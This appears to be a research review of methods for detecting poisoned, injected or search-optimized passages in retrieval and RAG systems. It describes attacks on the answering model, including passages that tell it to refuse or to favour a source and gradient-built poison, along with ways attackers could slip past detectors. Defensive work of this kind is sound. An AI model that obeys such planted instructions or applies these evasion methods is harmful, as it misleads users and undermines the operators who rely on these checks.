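On every dataset except TREC-COVID, the MS MARCO classifier caught toxic sentences almost as well as the ToxiGen classifier did, even though it wasn't trained on them. The ToxiGen classifier did much worse on random sentences, probably because toxic statements are recognizable on their own, while random sentences can be about any subject, so a classifier has to detect that they don't fit the rest of the document. The FiQA results are consistent with this explanation. Tamber and Lin suspect that the coarse language in FiQA's forum posts looked like injected toxic content.

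The failure to transfer between attacks in the Chen benchmark may therefore be partly due to a lack of variety in the training data. But changing one part of the training data can also affect detection of attacks covered by another part. The ToxiGen classifier missed 11.6% of query injections on SciFact, compared with 0.3% for the MS MARCO classifier, although both had the same training on query injection.

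Tamber and Lin describe detection as difficult, although the MS MARCO classifier seems to perform somewhat better than that suggests. The more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that their attacker inserts text without rephrasing it. Nobody has tested these classifiers on sentences like those that IDEM and CRAFT insert, which are about the query, whereas a random sentence changes the subject abruptly.

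In a follow-up, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) build the defence into the ranker by penalizing it during training whenever an injected copy of a passage scores higher than the original. Their tests included injections written with a language model. The share of sentence injections that raised a passage's score fell from 21.1% to 0.2% for a re-ranker and from 31.2% to 10.2% for a dense retriever. Training on small character and word edits didn't protect the re-ranker against injection, and the share of injections that raised its score increased slightly to 23.0%.

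### GEO-Flag's optimized pages and controls

A rewritten page has no single foreign sentence to find. Chu and colleagues built GEO-Flag to detect pages that someone has rewritten for AI search engines. Their benchmark has 3,200 texts for 400 queries about health, finance, technology and travel. For each query there are three unoptimized texts:

- **Human-written:** a page from before October 2022, when optimizing for AI search was not yet an established practice.
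- **AI-polished:** the same page after a language model has corrected its grammar and phrasing.
- **AI-generated:** a new article that a language model wrote from a summary of the page.

The other 2,000 texts are optimized versions of the human-written and AI-generated ones. The table lists the median word overlap for each method, and a higher figure means that more of the original wording was kept.

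| Method | Texts | What it does | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEO Strategy Pool | 400 | Applies 3 to 13 tactics, such as adding quotations, statistics or search keywords | 0.56 |
| AutoGEO | 400 | Applies rules learned from the preferences of AI search engines, at three strengths | 0.71 |
| Preference Manipulation Attack | 200 | Adds instructions to favor the source, persuasive claims, or both | 0.99 |
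| RAID G-SEO | 200 | Plans a rewrite around the likely questions of four kinds of reader | 0.58 |
| Meta-Optimization | 200 | Has a model rewrite the text, rate the result and revise it | 0.55 |
| Stealthy Strategy Pool | 200 | Uses the same tactics while avoiding obvious signs of optimization | 0.55 |
| Stealthy AutoGEO | 200 | Uses AutoGEO rules with the same precaution | 0.72 |
| Human GEO | 200 | Two people apply the tactics by hand | 0.63 |

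The detector receives one finished text, without its original or any information from the search engine. All texts for a given query go into the same set, either training or test, so the detector can't succeed by memorizing a subject. The test set has 602 optimized and 360 unoptimized texts.

Chu and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines precision with the share of optimized texts caught. Because most of the test texts are optimized, a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.770. The older detection methods hardly beat that. A classifier using GPT-2 perplexity reached 0.781, and one using the frequency of the most repeated keyword scored 0.770.

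### Authorship as a misleading cue

The best existing method, also one of the simplest, was a linear classifier that uses counts of words and word pairs, with more weight given to the rarer ones (TF-IDF). Its F1 was 0.880, compared with 0.862 for a fine-tuned ModernBERT.

Chu and colleagues then split the test set into four groups, by whether a text was optimized and whether its source was human or AI. Polished pages count as human because a person wrote the original. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates in the paper.

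| Detector | F1 | Worst-group accuracy | Unoptimized AI texts flagged | Unoptimized human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.880 | 0.375 | 75 of 120 | 16 of 240 |
| Pangram | 0.876 | 0.192 | 97 of 120 | 10 of 240 |
| ModernBERT | 0.862 | 0.725 | 33 of 120 | 3 of 240 |

Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, predictably flags AI-generated text. The word-frequency classifier made much the same mistake, even though it was trained only on labels for optimization. Both would probably flag an ordinary article that a publisher used AI to write.

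A detector can use authorship as a shortcut on this benchmark, because a language model had written or edited about 91% of the optimized texts, compared with 67% of the unoptimized ones. Light editing doesn't seem to be the main trigger, since AI had polished half of the 240 human texts and the detectors flagged few of them. Chu and colleagues note that these comparisons can't prove what any detector uses, but the gaps are hard to explain unless the detectors respond to authorship.

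The same shortcut causes detectors to miss some optimized pages. ModernBERT caught every Meta-Optimization text but only 24 of the 54 texts that people had optimized by hand. GPTZero, another detector of AI writing, caught four of those 54. An attacker could avoid these detectors by hiring an editor, without knowing how the detectors work.

### Intervention-Paired Training

Chu and colleagues' remedy, Intervention-Paired Training (IPT), uses the fact that the benchmark contains the same text before and after each change. The detector gives a text x a score z(x), which is positive if it considers the text more likely optimized than not. Training combines three losses:

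1. **Classify single texts.** The loss L_cls is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on labelled texts, as in the Chen benchmark's classifiers.
2. **Raise the score after optimization.** For an original x_o and its optimized version x_g, the loss is L₊ = max(0, m − z(x_g) + z(x_o)), averaged over all such pairs. It reaches zero once the optimized version scores at least m higher. Chu and colleagues set m to 2.
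3. **Keep the score steady after polishing.** For an original x_o and its AI-polished version x_p, the loss is L₀ = |z(x_p) − z(x_o)|, again averaged over the pairs.

The total is

L = L_cls + α · L₊ + β · L₀

with α and β both set to 1.

Suppose a human-written page scores −1.5, its optimized version 0.1 and its polished version −0.9. Optimization raised the score by 1.6, which is 0.4 short of the margin, so L₊ is 0.4. Polishing should not change the score, but it raised it by 0.6, so L₀ is 0.6. Training pushes the optimized score up and brings the other two together. After training, the detector needs only the page it is scoring.

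The pairs make authorship less useful as a cue. If a detector adds 3 points to anything AI-generated, an AI-generated page and its optimized version both get the 3 points, and the difference between their scores stays the same. The second loss therefore doesn't reward adding those points. But when a language model optimizes a human-written page, it also introduces AI phrasing. The polished pairs help in this case by training the detector not to change the score for AI editing alone.

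IPT raised ModernBERT's F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 and its worst-group accuracy from 0.725 to 0.883. With IPT, the model missed 50 optimized test texts, compared with 119 for the ordinary version, and wrongly flagged 16 unoptimized ones, compared with 36. Most of the gain therefore came from detecting more of the optimized texts. In a version that also classifies the optimization method, the share of hand-optimized texts identified correctly rose from 33% to 76%.

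A more direct way to suppress authorship is to train the model so that a second classifier cannot recover the original author type from the model's internal features. This worked less well, with an F1 of 0.897.

IPT still flagged 14 of the 120 unoptimized AI texts (11.7%) but only 2 of the 240 human ones (0.8%). One reason may be that every polished pair starts from a human-written page, so only the ordinary classification loss trains the detector not to flag unoptimized articles that are fully AI-generated.

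With the polishing weight β set to 0.5, F1 was slightly lower at 0.931, but the gap between the two false-positive rates shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 2.5. The published figures imply at most 12 false alarms at that setting, so it might be the better choice for the web, where most pages are presumably unoptimized.

All eight methods appear in both training and testing, so these results don't show how IPT would do on a method absent from training. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding new pairs as new methods appear.

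### How many retrieved pages are optimized?

Chu and colleagues' estimate of 8.9%, mentioned earlier, is simply the share of pages that the IPT detector flagged: 898 of the 10,095 that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. Correcting it means subtracting the false alarms and adding the optimized pages that the detector missed. If π is the true share of optimized pages and p is the share flagged, then

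p = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

so π = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). TPR is again the share caught, and FPR the false-positive rate.

The paper has two sets of error rates. In a separate test on 281 new queries, the detector flagged 3 of 281 unoptimized pages and caught 250 of 281 optimized ones:

π = (0.0890 − 0.0107) / (0.8897 − 0.0107) = 0.089

The correction changes nothing, because about 98 false alarms happen to cancel about 99 missed pages. But the unoptimized pages in this test all date from before October 2022, and none was AI-generated. The researchers collected them in the same way as the human-written training pages, which came from only 14 sites.

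On the main test set, a third of the unoptimized texts are AI-generated. The detector flagged 16 of 360 unoptimized texts and caught 552 of 602 optimized ones:

π = (0.0890 − 0.0444) / (0.9169 − 0.0444) = 0.051

On these rates, about 426 of the 898 flagged pages would be false alarms.

The answer therefore depends on how much of the honest web is AI-written. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing in a tenth of a random sample of pages. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) reports that the share was more than a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 13.6% of the sites in Bing's results for how-to searches were mostly machine-written. *SlopShape* (2026) cites an industry estimate that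 roughly half of new English articles are AI-written.

The table applies the detector's error rates for human and AI texts to different mixtures of the two.

| Unoptimized pages that are AI-written | False-positive rate (%) | Corrected share optimized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| 13.6% | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| One third | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Half | 6.3 | 3.1 |

The audit data can also be used to check for false alarms. Of the 292 pages with a stated modification date outside 2023 to 2026, the detector flagged 12, or 4.1%. Most of these pages are presumably older, and few publishers were optimizing for AI search before 2023. If all 12 are false alarms and the same rate applies to newer pages, the corrected share is about 5.6%.

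Small samples add further uncertainty. The first calculation relies on only three false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.1%, which would put the corrected share between 6.8% and 9.6%. The paper's own interval of 8.4% to 9.5% accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of pages.

The estimate could also be too low, because real publishers may use methods that aren't in the benchmark and the detector might catch fewer of them. If it caught only half, the second calculation would give 9.8% instead of 5.1%. The evidence suggests that several percent of retrieved pages look optimized in the benchmark's sense, but it doesn't support 8.9% as a precise figure.

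The increase over time is somewhat more convincing. The flagged share was 7.0% for pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026. AI writing spread over the same period, so part of the increase may be false alarms. But even if AI had written every unoptimized page from 2026, a false-positive rate of 11.7% would not account for all of the 16.4%. Only a fifth of the pages had a usable date, and the 11.7% comes from 120 texts.

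Differences between sites may also reflect the training data. The detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages or 73 Healthline pages, but both sites supplied human-written training examples, so it may simply have learned to classify their style as unoptimized.

### Optimized, AI-written and deceptive

On Amazon, the detector flagged 11 of 54 pages. Chu and colleagues present one of them, a page for a phone plan, as showing strong signs of optimization. An AI system could easily reuse the page's short statements of the price, the data limit and the countries covered, but a seller who knew nothing about AI search might have written the same list for shoppers.

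A page can be optimized, AI-written or deceptive without being either of the others, as these examples show.

| Text | Optimized? | AI-written? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor adds accurate statistics to a clinic's page so that AI search will cite it | Yes | No | No |
| A shop has AI write plain assembly instructions | No | Yes | No |
| Someone posts a false health claim with no thought of search | No | No | Yes |
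| IDEM adds its false sentence about prenatal vitamins | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A classifier learns to predict whatever its training labels record. Chu and colleagues label a text as optimized if they applied one of the eight methods to it, whether or not the result is true or useful. These labels therefore don't show whether a document is manipulated, meaning that it ranks higher than its content merits. Chu and colleagues note that optimization isn't inherently malicious, and they intend their detector for transparency and risk analysis, not automatic removal.

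AI authorship is probably the easiest of the three to detect when nobody is hiding it. According to *SlopShape*, a trained classifier separates unedited AI blog posts from human ones almost perfectly, but becomes unreliable once someone rewords the AI posts. He et al. improve accuracy by judging whole sites. With one page per site, their method missed 15.2% of mostly machine-written sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. Judging whole sites might also help detect optimization, since a publisher who optimizes one page has probably optimized others.

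AI authorship is still not a good proxy for manipulation. If a tenth of honest pages were AI-written, a filter based on Pangram would remove about 12% of all honest pages, assuming the same error rates as on the benchmark.

Optimization is easier to detect when it adds visible content. In *GEO-Bench*, a language model set to flag 6% of original texts caught about three-quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics, but only 10% of those that made the text sound more authoritative. How easily an edit is detected has little to do with whether it is dishonest, since an accurate statistic may help the reader more than a confident tone, which adds no information.

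Detecting deception requires facts from outside the text. Chu and colleagues take a step toward this by auditing the sources that flagged pages cite. A language model rates how accountable each source's publisher is, and a program checks whether the link works. Of 6,663 citations, 69% got the lowest rating, mostly because they led to sources with little editorial control. The share was 74% on flagged pages that Gemini returned and 46% on those that Google Search returned.

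The audit doesn't check whether a source supports the claim or whether the claim is true, and 409 of the 898 flagged pages had no citations to check. It also covers only flagged pages, so it can't show whether optimized pages cite worse sources than ordinary ones. Running the same audit on a sample of unflagged pages would allow that comparison.

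## Detecting poisoned passages from the retriever's vectors and gradients

The operator of a search system can examine more than the text of each page. The system stores a vector for every document and can log which queries return it. With the retriever's weights, the operator can also compute the gradients of each similarity score. Most detectors that use this information look for corpus poisoning.

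### The first attack and the first two checks

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, introduced corpus poisoning against dense retrievers. Earlier attacks promoted a document for one query or a handful. This one looks for a passage a that matches a large group of n sample queries as well as possible:

maximize (1/n) · Σᵢ ⟨E_q(qᵢ), E_p(a)⟩

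E_q and E_p turn queries and passages into vectors, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which the retriever uses as its similarity score. The attack starts from a real passage. It picks one of the passage's 50 tokens at random, uses gradients to list the 100 most promising replacements, and chooses the one that raises the score most. It repeats this replacement step 5,000 times. To cover more queries, the attacker first groups them with K-means, which divides vectors into K clusters around K average points, and then builds one passage per group.

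The table shows how often a poisoned passage reached the top 20 for new queries from Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage (%) | 10 passages (%) | 50 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

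With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded against each of these retrievers on at least half of the queries. Passages built for Contriever never succeeded against BM25.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed two checks. The first is text likelihood, which, measured with GPT-2, separated ten poisoned passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. But this check has the weaknesses of any fluency test. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes an attack whose passages are nonsense to a reader but hard to detect by perplexity.

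The second check is vector length. The inner product equals ‖E_q(q)‖ · ‖E_p(p)‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. No passage can point in the same direction as hundreds of unrelated queries, so the attack gains mainly by making the passage's vector longer. An operator can prevent this by limiting the length to a constant α:

E_clip(p) = E_p(p) · min(‖E_p(p)‖, α) / ‖E_p(p)‖

The paper's equation has the fraction upside down, which would lengthen long vectors further. With α = 1.75, a vector of length 3.5 loses half its score. At that setting, the attack's success against Contriever fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, and retrieval accuracy without an attack fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. Shortening the vectors adds negligible computation at search time, because the operator can do it once, when building the index.

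Clipping changes scores without flagging any passages, so it has no false-positive rate. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* tests a filter that removes passages with overlong vectors. With Contriever, the filter removed at least 95% of the poisoned passages from three attacks, but it also reduced ranking quality by more than a third on HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, even without an attack. With DPR, it removed at most 13% of the poisoned passages and usually almost none.

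The length test also doesn't work on the many retrievers that scale every vector to length 1. It is less reliable against an attacker who targets a single question, because the poisoned passage's vector can closely match the direction of the question's vector and so doesn't need to be as long.

### Centroids, clusters and hubs

Poisoned passages may also have unusual positions relative to other documents. The simplest test measures a document's distance from the collection's centroid, which is the average of all document vectors:

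d(x) = 1 − cos(eₓ, c̄)

Here eₓ is the document's vector and c̄ is the centroid. In a collection about gardening, a page on tax law would be far from the centroid even if no one had manipulated it.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a filter that looks for documents that are too close to a centroid. It divides the collection into K clusters and removes document x if

sim(eₓ, μₖ) > τ

where μₖ is the centroid of the document's own cluster, sim is cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. The reasoning is that poisoned passages for the same question tend to have similar wording, so their vectors bunch together.

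This works best if the poisoned passages form their own cluster. In a collection of a million documents split into 100 clusters, five poisoned passages would have almost no effect on the centroid of a 10,000-document cluster. The filter would then mostly remove the most typical legitimate pages on each topic. It could also remove legitimate near-duplicates, such as syndicated news stories. Clustering makes more sense on the short list of passages returned for one query, which is how TrustRAG uses it.

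*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) looks for hubs, items that a retriever returns for unusually many queries. Some hubs occur naturally, but attackers can also build them. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which one item optimized on 100 queries became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

Their scanner needs the vectors and the search index, but no gradients. It can use real queries or make substitutes from document vectors and cluster centroids. After running the queries, it counts how often each document appears in the top k results, with more weight for high positions and close matches. It then compares each document's count h(x) with the rest:

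z(x) = (h(x) − median(h)) / MAD(h)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the counts from their median. A few extreme hubs would distort the mean and standard deviation but have little effect on medians.

A second score measures whether the document appears for many kinds of query:

H(x) = −Σ_c p_c · log p_c / log C

C is the number of query clusters, and p_c is the share of the document's appearances that come from cluster c. A knitting page that appears for only one cluster of knitting questions scores 0, and a page that appears equally often for every cluster scores 1. A third test adds random noise to the query vectors and checks whether the document keeps appearing.

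Habler and colleagues tested the scanner on two image collections and FiQA, with hubs built from gradients or from cluster centers. It found 90% of the hubs when allowed to flag 0.2% of all items, and all of them at 0.4%. When poison is rare, nearly all of those alerts are false, so 0.2% is also roughly the false-positive rate. In a collection of a million passages, that is about 2,000 alerts. A stricter threshold might work, since in a test on a million MS MARCO passages the planted hubs scored 5.8 times as high as the 99th percentile of clean passages. The default settings are much looser and label the top 1% of scores as high risk, which would be 10,000 passages even in a clean collection of that size. Habler and colleagues put the operational overhead at 0.1%.

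The z-score is also hard to compute for a large collection. With 10,000 sample queries and ten results each, at most 100,000 of a million passages can appear in the results. The median count and the MAD are then both zero, so the formula divides by zero unless the software has a fallback.

An attacker can make a hub harder to spot by building it for one topic, such as medical advice. Scanning each topic separately found all the targeted hubs that a global scan had missed. But the scanner would probably miss a passage written for a single question, because it isn't a hub for any topic.

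### Why the same detector can fail on another collection

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, ran the same attack and detectors on two collections. One contains 96,561 Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the other contains 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security Q&A forum. The attacker knows the embedding model or a similar one and plants two documents. The "sleeper" discusses legitimate topics but contains phrases that link it to the "trigger", which gives harmful instructions, such as how to turn off a company's login checks. A gradient-guided search then changes up to 15% of the tokens.

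The four detectors use different signals. One is distance from the centroid. Another is the average rarity of a document's words within the collection, and a third looks for pairs of documents that keep appearing together. The fourth, query pattern differential (QPD), compares how often a document appears for sensitive queries, f_s, and for harmless ones, f_b:

QPD(x) = f_s(x) / (f_s(x) + f_b(x))

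A document that appears for 40% of sensitive queries and 2% of harmless ones has a QPD of 0.95. The table gives each detector's best F1.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Pairs appearing together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Query pattern differential | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Thornton attributes the gap to vocabulary. Words like "bypass" and "exfiltration" are rare in an encyclopedia but ordinary on a security forum, so the same document stands out in the encyclopedia but not on the forum. The centroid test probably behaves similarly, since instructions for disabling a login check are far from the average Wikipedia article but close to the average security question.

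QPD's better score on Wikipedia is a little surprising, because in the first round of tests there, the planted documents also appeared for 50% to 70% of the harmless queries, which lowers their QPD. The likely explanation is that many honest answers on a security forum also appear mainly for sensitive queries, while few encyclopedia articles do.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, QPD caught two-thirds of the poisoned passages on Wikipedia and one-sixth on the forum. Thornton estimates that this rate would produce 9.7 false alerts a day on Wikipedia and 6.8 on the forum. Those figures are 0.01% of the number of documents, so they assume one scan of each collection per day. QPD takes little compute, but the operator needs query logs and a way to decide which queries are sensitive.

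These numbers are too uncertain to use for planning. The comparison covers only nine attacks per collection, and Thornton calls the detection results exploratory. Some of the results also conflict. On the forum, the rare-word detector reportedly caught two-thirds of the poisoned documents with 68 false alarms. Even with only three poisoned documents, that would give an F1 of about 0.05, five times the best score in the table. The vocabulary explanation is still plausible, and is a good reason to test a detector on the collection it will protect.

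Thornton mainly recommends combining vector search with BM25. On the forum, this reduced the share of attacks that placed both documents in the top five from 38% to zero. But when the attack also optimized for BM25, both documents reached the top five every time. Between 20% and 44% of these attacks also stayed hidden from harmless queries, compared with 6% for the original attack on vector search alone. The stronger attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, which made it easier to succeed.

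### GMTP: masking the tokens that drive the score

A passage built with gradients often depends on a few odd tokens for its high similarity score. GMTP, the gradient-based detector in the wiki example, relies on this. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* sets out four steps for checking the passages retrieved for a query:

1. **Find the influential tokens.** For each token t in document d, GMTP computes g_t = ‖∇ Sim(q, d)‖, the size of the similarity score's gradient with respect to that token's vector. It keeps tokens with above-average values, up to a maximum of ten.
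2. **Mask them.** It hides these tokens one at a time and has BERT estimate the probability of the original token in each position.
3. **Average the lowest probabilities.** The mean of the five lowest is the document's P-score.
4. **Apply a threshold.** GMTP removes the document if its P-score is below τ = λ · P̄, where P̄ is the average P-score of documents known to be relevant to 1,000 training queries. The default for λ is 0.1.

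For DPR on Natural Questions, the average P-score was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225. Poisoned passages had average P-scores below 0.001.

The researchers tested three attacks. PoisonedRAG plants five passages per question, each with a false paragraph and, in this version, 30 optimized tokens. Phantom and Adversarial Decoding plant passages that appear when a query contains the word "iPhone" and that include an instruction for the language model to refuse to answer. Adversarial Decoding is also designed to keep its text fluent.

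Across these attacks and three retrievers (DPR, Contriever and ColBERT), GMTP removed at least 95.7% of the poisoned passages that the retrievers returned. A perplexity filter did as well as GMTP on PoisonedRAG and Phantom, but its removal rate on Adversarial Decoding ranged from 2% to 87%. GMTP's false-positive rate was 2.3% to 5.1%.

The false-positive rate may understate the damage. The paper measures ranking quality with nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. On MS MARCO with DPR, GMTP reduced nDCG from 0.171 to as little as 0.114 without any attack, even though its false-positive rate there was only about 4% to 5%. A one-third drop is hard to explain unless GMTP removes relevant passages more often than other honest ones. This could happen because the words that link a relevant passage to its query are often names and technical terms, which BERT predicts poorly.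 The loss was smaller on Natural Questions, and nDCG improved in one test there.

The paper also varies the number of optimized tokens in PoisonedRAG. The table gives the results for DPR on Natural Questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Optimized tokens | Poisoned passages retrieved, of 1,000 | Removed by GMTP (%) | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4 | 140 |
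| 5 | 571 | 96.3 | 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9 | 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100.0 | 0 |

An attacker facing GMTP would therefore do best to optimize only one token, because step 3 averages the token probabilities. If one of the five tokens has a probability of 0.0001 and the other four have 0.2, the P-score is 0.16, well above the threshold. The researchers did not test false passages with no optimized tokens, but expect GMTP to have trouble detecting them. The one-token results suggest that the retriever would still return many such passages, because a false paragraph about the question is similar to it.

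GMTP needs the retriever's weights and can require up to 100 BERT predictions per query for ten results. In the paper's own tests, it was about 20% faster than the perplexity filter.

### ProGRank: penalizing unstable gradients

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, also assume that many poisoned passages depend on a few features for their high scores. If so, small random changes should disturb those scores more than an honest passage's. ProGRank uses this to re-rank the candidates:

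1. **Score the passage.** The starting point is s, the cosine similarity between the query and passage vectors.
2. **Perturb it.** ProGRank repeats the calculation 20 times, randomly hiding some of the passage's tokens and switching off some units inside the encoder.
3. **Compute a gradient for each run.** The gradient g_r shows how the score in run r would respond to changes in a small set of the retriever's parameters. These belong to one LayerNorm module, a component that rescales signals inside the network. ProGRank never changes the parameters themselves.
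4. **Measure agreement.** With ḡ as the average gradient, Rep = ‖ḡ‖ / √(mean of ‖g_r‖²). This is 1 if all the gradients are identical and close to 0 if they cancel out. The first penalty is P_rep = −log Rep.
5. **Measure spread.** Each run gets a stability score c_r = exp(−4 · ‖g_r − ḡ‖ / ‖ḡ‖). ProGRank takes the 10th percentile of these scores, c, so that the least stable runs matter most. It calculates P = −(log c) / c and limits the result to at most 6 with P_dr = 6P / (P + 6).
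6. **Re-rank.** The new score is s − w · (P_rep + P_dr). The weight w is the sigmoid of s − μ, where μ is roughly the score needed to be among the top √n of n candidates.

Suppose there are two runs and the gradient has two components. An honest passage has gradients (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which nearly agree, so its agreement penalty is 0.005 and its spread penalty is 0.54. A poisoned passage has gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), with penalties of 0.35 and 5.84. If the honest passage has a cosine score of 0.75, the poisoned one has 0.85, and μ is 0.6, their final scores are about 0.46 and −2.6, so the honest passage now ranks higher.

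The weight w is supposed to concentrate the penalty on high-ranking candidates. But cosine scores on a short list often differ by only a few tenths, and the sigmoid is 0.57 at 0.3 and 0.43 at −0.3. The published formula therefore gives most candidates about half their penalty. Since the penalties can exceed 6 and a cosine can't exceed 1, stability can easily outweigh relevance.

Yin and colleagues tested three gradient-based attacks, PoisonedRAG, LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG. The table shows their results averaged over Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. Each dataset had 100 queries, and each query had 50 clean passages plus the poisoned passages. GRADA is a graph-based re-ranking method.

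| Defence | Attack success (%) | Correct answers under attack (%) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 8.5 | – |
| RAGuard | 35.6 | 40.2 | 118.2 |
| GMTP | 6.1 | 22.2 | 14.6 |
| GRADA | 5.4 | 42.6 | 0.9 |
| ProGRank | 0.0 | 40.6 | 4.7 |

ProGRank stopped every attack, as measured by a language model judging the answers. GRADA did better in the other columns, with slightly more correct answers in a fifth of the time. GMTP also stopped most attacks, but the system gave far fewer correct answers with it, which is consistent with the suspicion that GMTP removes relevant passages.

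Because ProGRank re-ranks passages and removes none, it has no false-positive rate. The closest substitute is how it changes answer quality when there is no attack. F1 fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, and overlap with reference answers fell from 0.235 to 0.202 on MS MARCO, but the share of exact matches rose from 17.5% to 22.5% on Natural Questions.

ProGRank needs no training or additional language model. The amount of computation depends on the number of candidate passages. With 50 clean passages and five poisoned ones, 20 runs per passage require 1,100 gradient calculations per query.

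Detection from vectors and gradients requires a retriever's weights, but not necessarily those of the deployed retriever. An operator who rents an embedding service can compute the scores and gradients on an open surrogate model. This works only if the surrogate responds to poisoned passages much as the deployed retriever does. It may not, because passages optimized for one retriever often have no effect on another.

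### Checking how the model uses the passages

The remaining detectors use the language model that writes the answer, so they can flag a false passage that looks normal to the retriever.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) filters retrieved passages in two stages. The first uses K-means to divide the passages retrieved for one query into two groups, and removes a tight group if its members also share long sequences of words. The wording check is meant to protect clean passages grouped with a single poisoned one. In the second stage, the language model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict, and chooses which source to answer from.

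The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model.

| Poisoned share of passages | No defence (%) | First stage only (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (one passage) | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 40% | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 6 | 2 |

A single poisoned passage has no other poisoned passages to cluster with, so the first stage is weak against it and detection relies mostly on the second. The full system also kept attack success rates low for prompt injection and Adversarial Decoding.

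The main tests report accuracy without an attack instead of a false-positive rate. In the same setting, TrustRAG raised this accuracy from 71% to 82%. But in the GMTP paper's tests with the older Llama 2 7B, TrustRAG lowered accuracy on clean passages from 59.5% to 36.0%. Its second stage relies on what the model learned in training, so it may harm a system whose model has poor knowledge of the subject. TrustRAG needs the passages' vectors and the ability to prompt the model, which can be closed. It takes a little over twice as long as ordinary RAG.

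TRACE, from Chen and colleagues' work on token influence, looks for an answer that several passages all push the model towards. It works in two phases:

1. **Search for keywords.** TRACE computes the gradient of the model's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:" with respect to each token in a passage. It selects the five tokens with the largest gradients, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. Neighbouring tokens join into phrases, and a phrase becomes a candidate if it occurs in at least four of the five passages.
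2. **Verify them.** TRACE repeats the calculation with each candidate as the text to be predicted. It raises an alert if a token from the candidate is among the three most influential in at least three passages.

With these settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of PoisonedRAG attacks, with a false-positive rate of 13.2%. Requiring four passages in both phases cut the false-positive rate to 7.7%, but TRACE also detected fewer attacks. An alert often reveals the attacker's chosen answer, which could help an investigator find related passages.

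The false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking. If one question in 100 were poisoned, 10,000 questions would produce 88 correct alerts and about 1,300 false ones. Many false alerts occur because clean passages support the same answer. On 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer, the false-positive rate rose to 39.2%. Retrieving more passages without adjusting the thresholds also raised the rate, to 58.3% with ten passages and 84.8% with 20.

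TRACE usually misses sparse attacks. When one of five passages was poisoned, it raised an alert 10.0% of the time, less often than on clean results. Lower thresholds raised this to 68.4% but would also cause more false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE only against PoisonedRAG and recommend it as a first screening step. It needs the answering model's weights but no access to the retriever. In a comparison using looser thresholds, it took about one second per question with Llama 3.1 8B and nine with Qwen 3.5 4B.

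*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's internal activity to label its answers as correct or poisoned. Just before the model starts its answer, RevPRAG records every layer's activations (the outputs of its internal units) for the last input token. A second neural network, trained on labelled examples, turns these activations into a short vector. RevPRAG then gives the answer the label of the nearest of about 100 stored examples.

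In tests with PoisonedRAG on five language models and three datasets, RevPRAG caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. The false-positive rate was usually 1% to 2% but reached 7.0%. Results were similar for two other attacks, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. Unlike TRACE, RevPRAG still worked when only one of five passages was poisoned, catching at least 97% of the resulting answers.

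Tan and colleagues count a false positive only when RevPRAG flags a correct answer. Language models also make ordinary mistakes, which belong to neither training class. A live system would produce many such answers, so its alert rate could differ considerably from the published one.

RevPRAG needs the answering model's activations, so it suits companies that host their own model or providers that build it into their service. Classification takes about two milliseconds per answer, because the model produces the activations anyway. Collecting successful attacks as training data takes more effort, and Tan and colleagues propose building new datasets as new attacks appear. RevPRAG flags an answer without identifying the passage responsible, so the operator still has to find and remove it.

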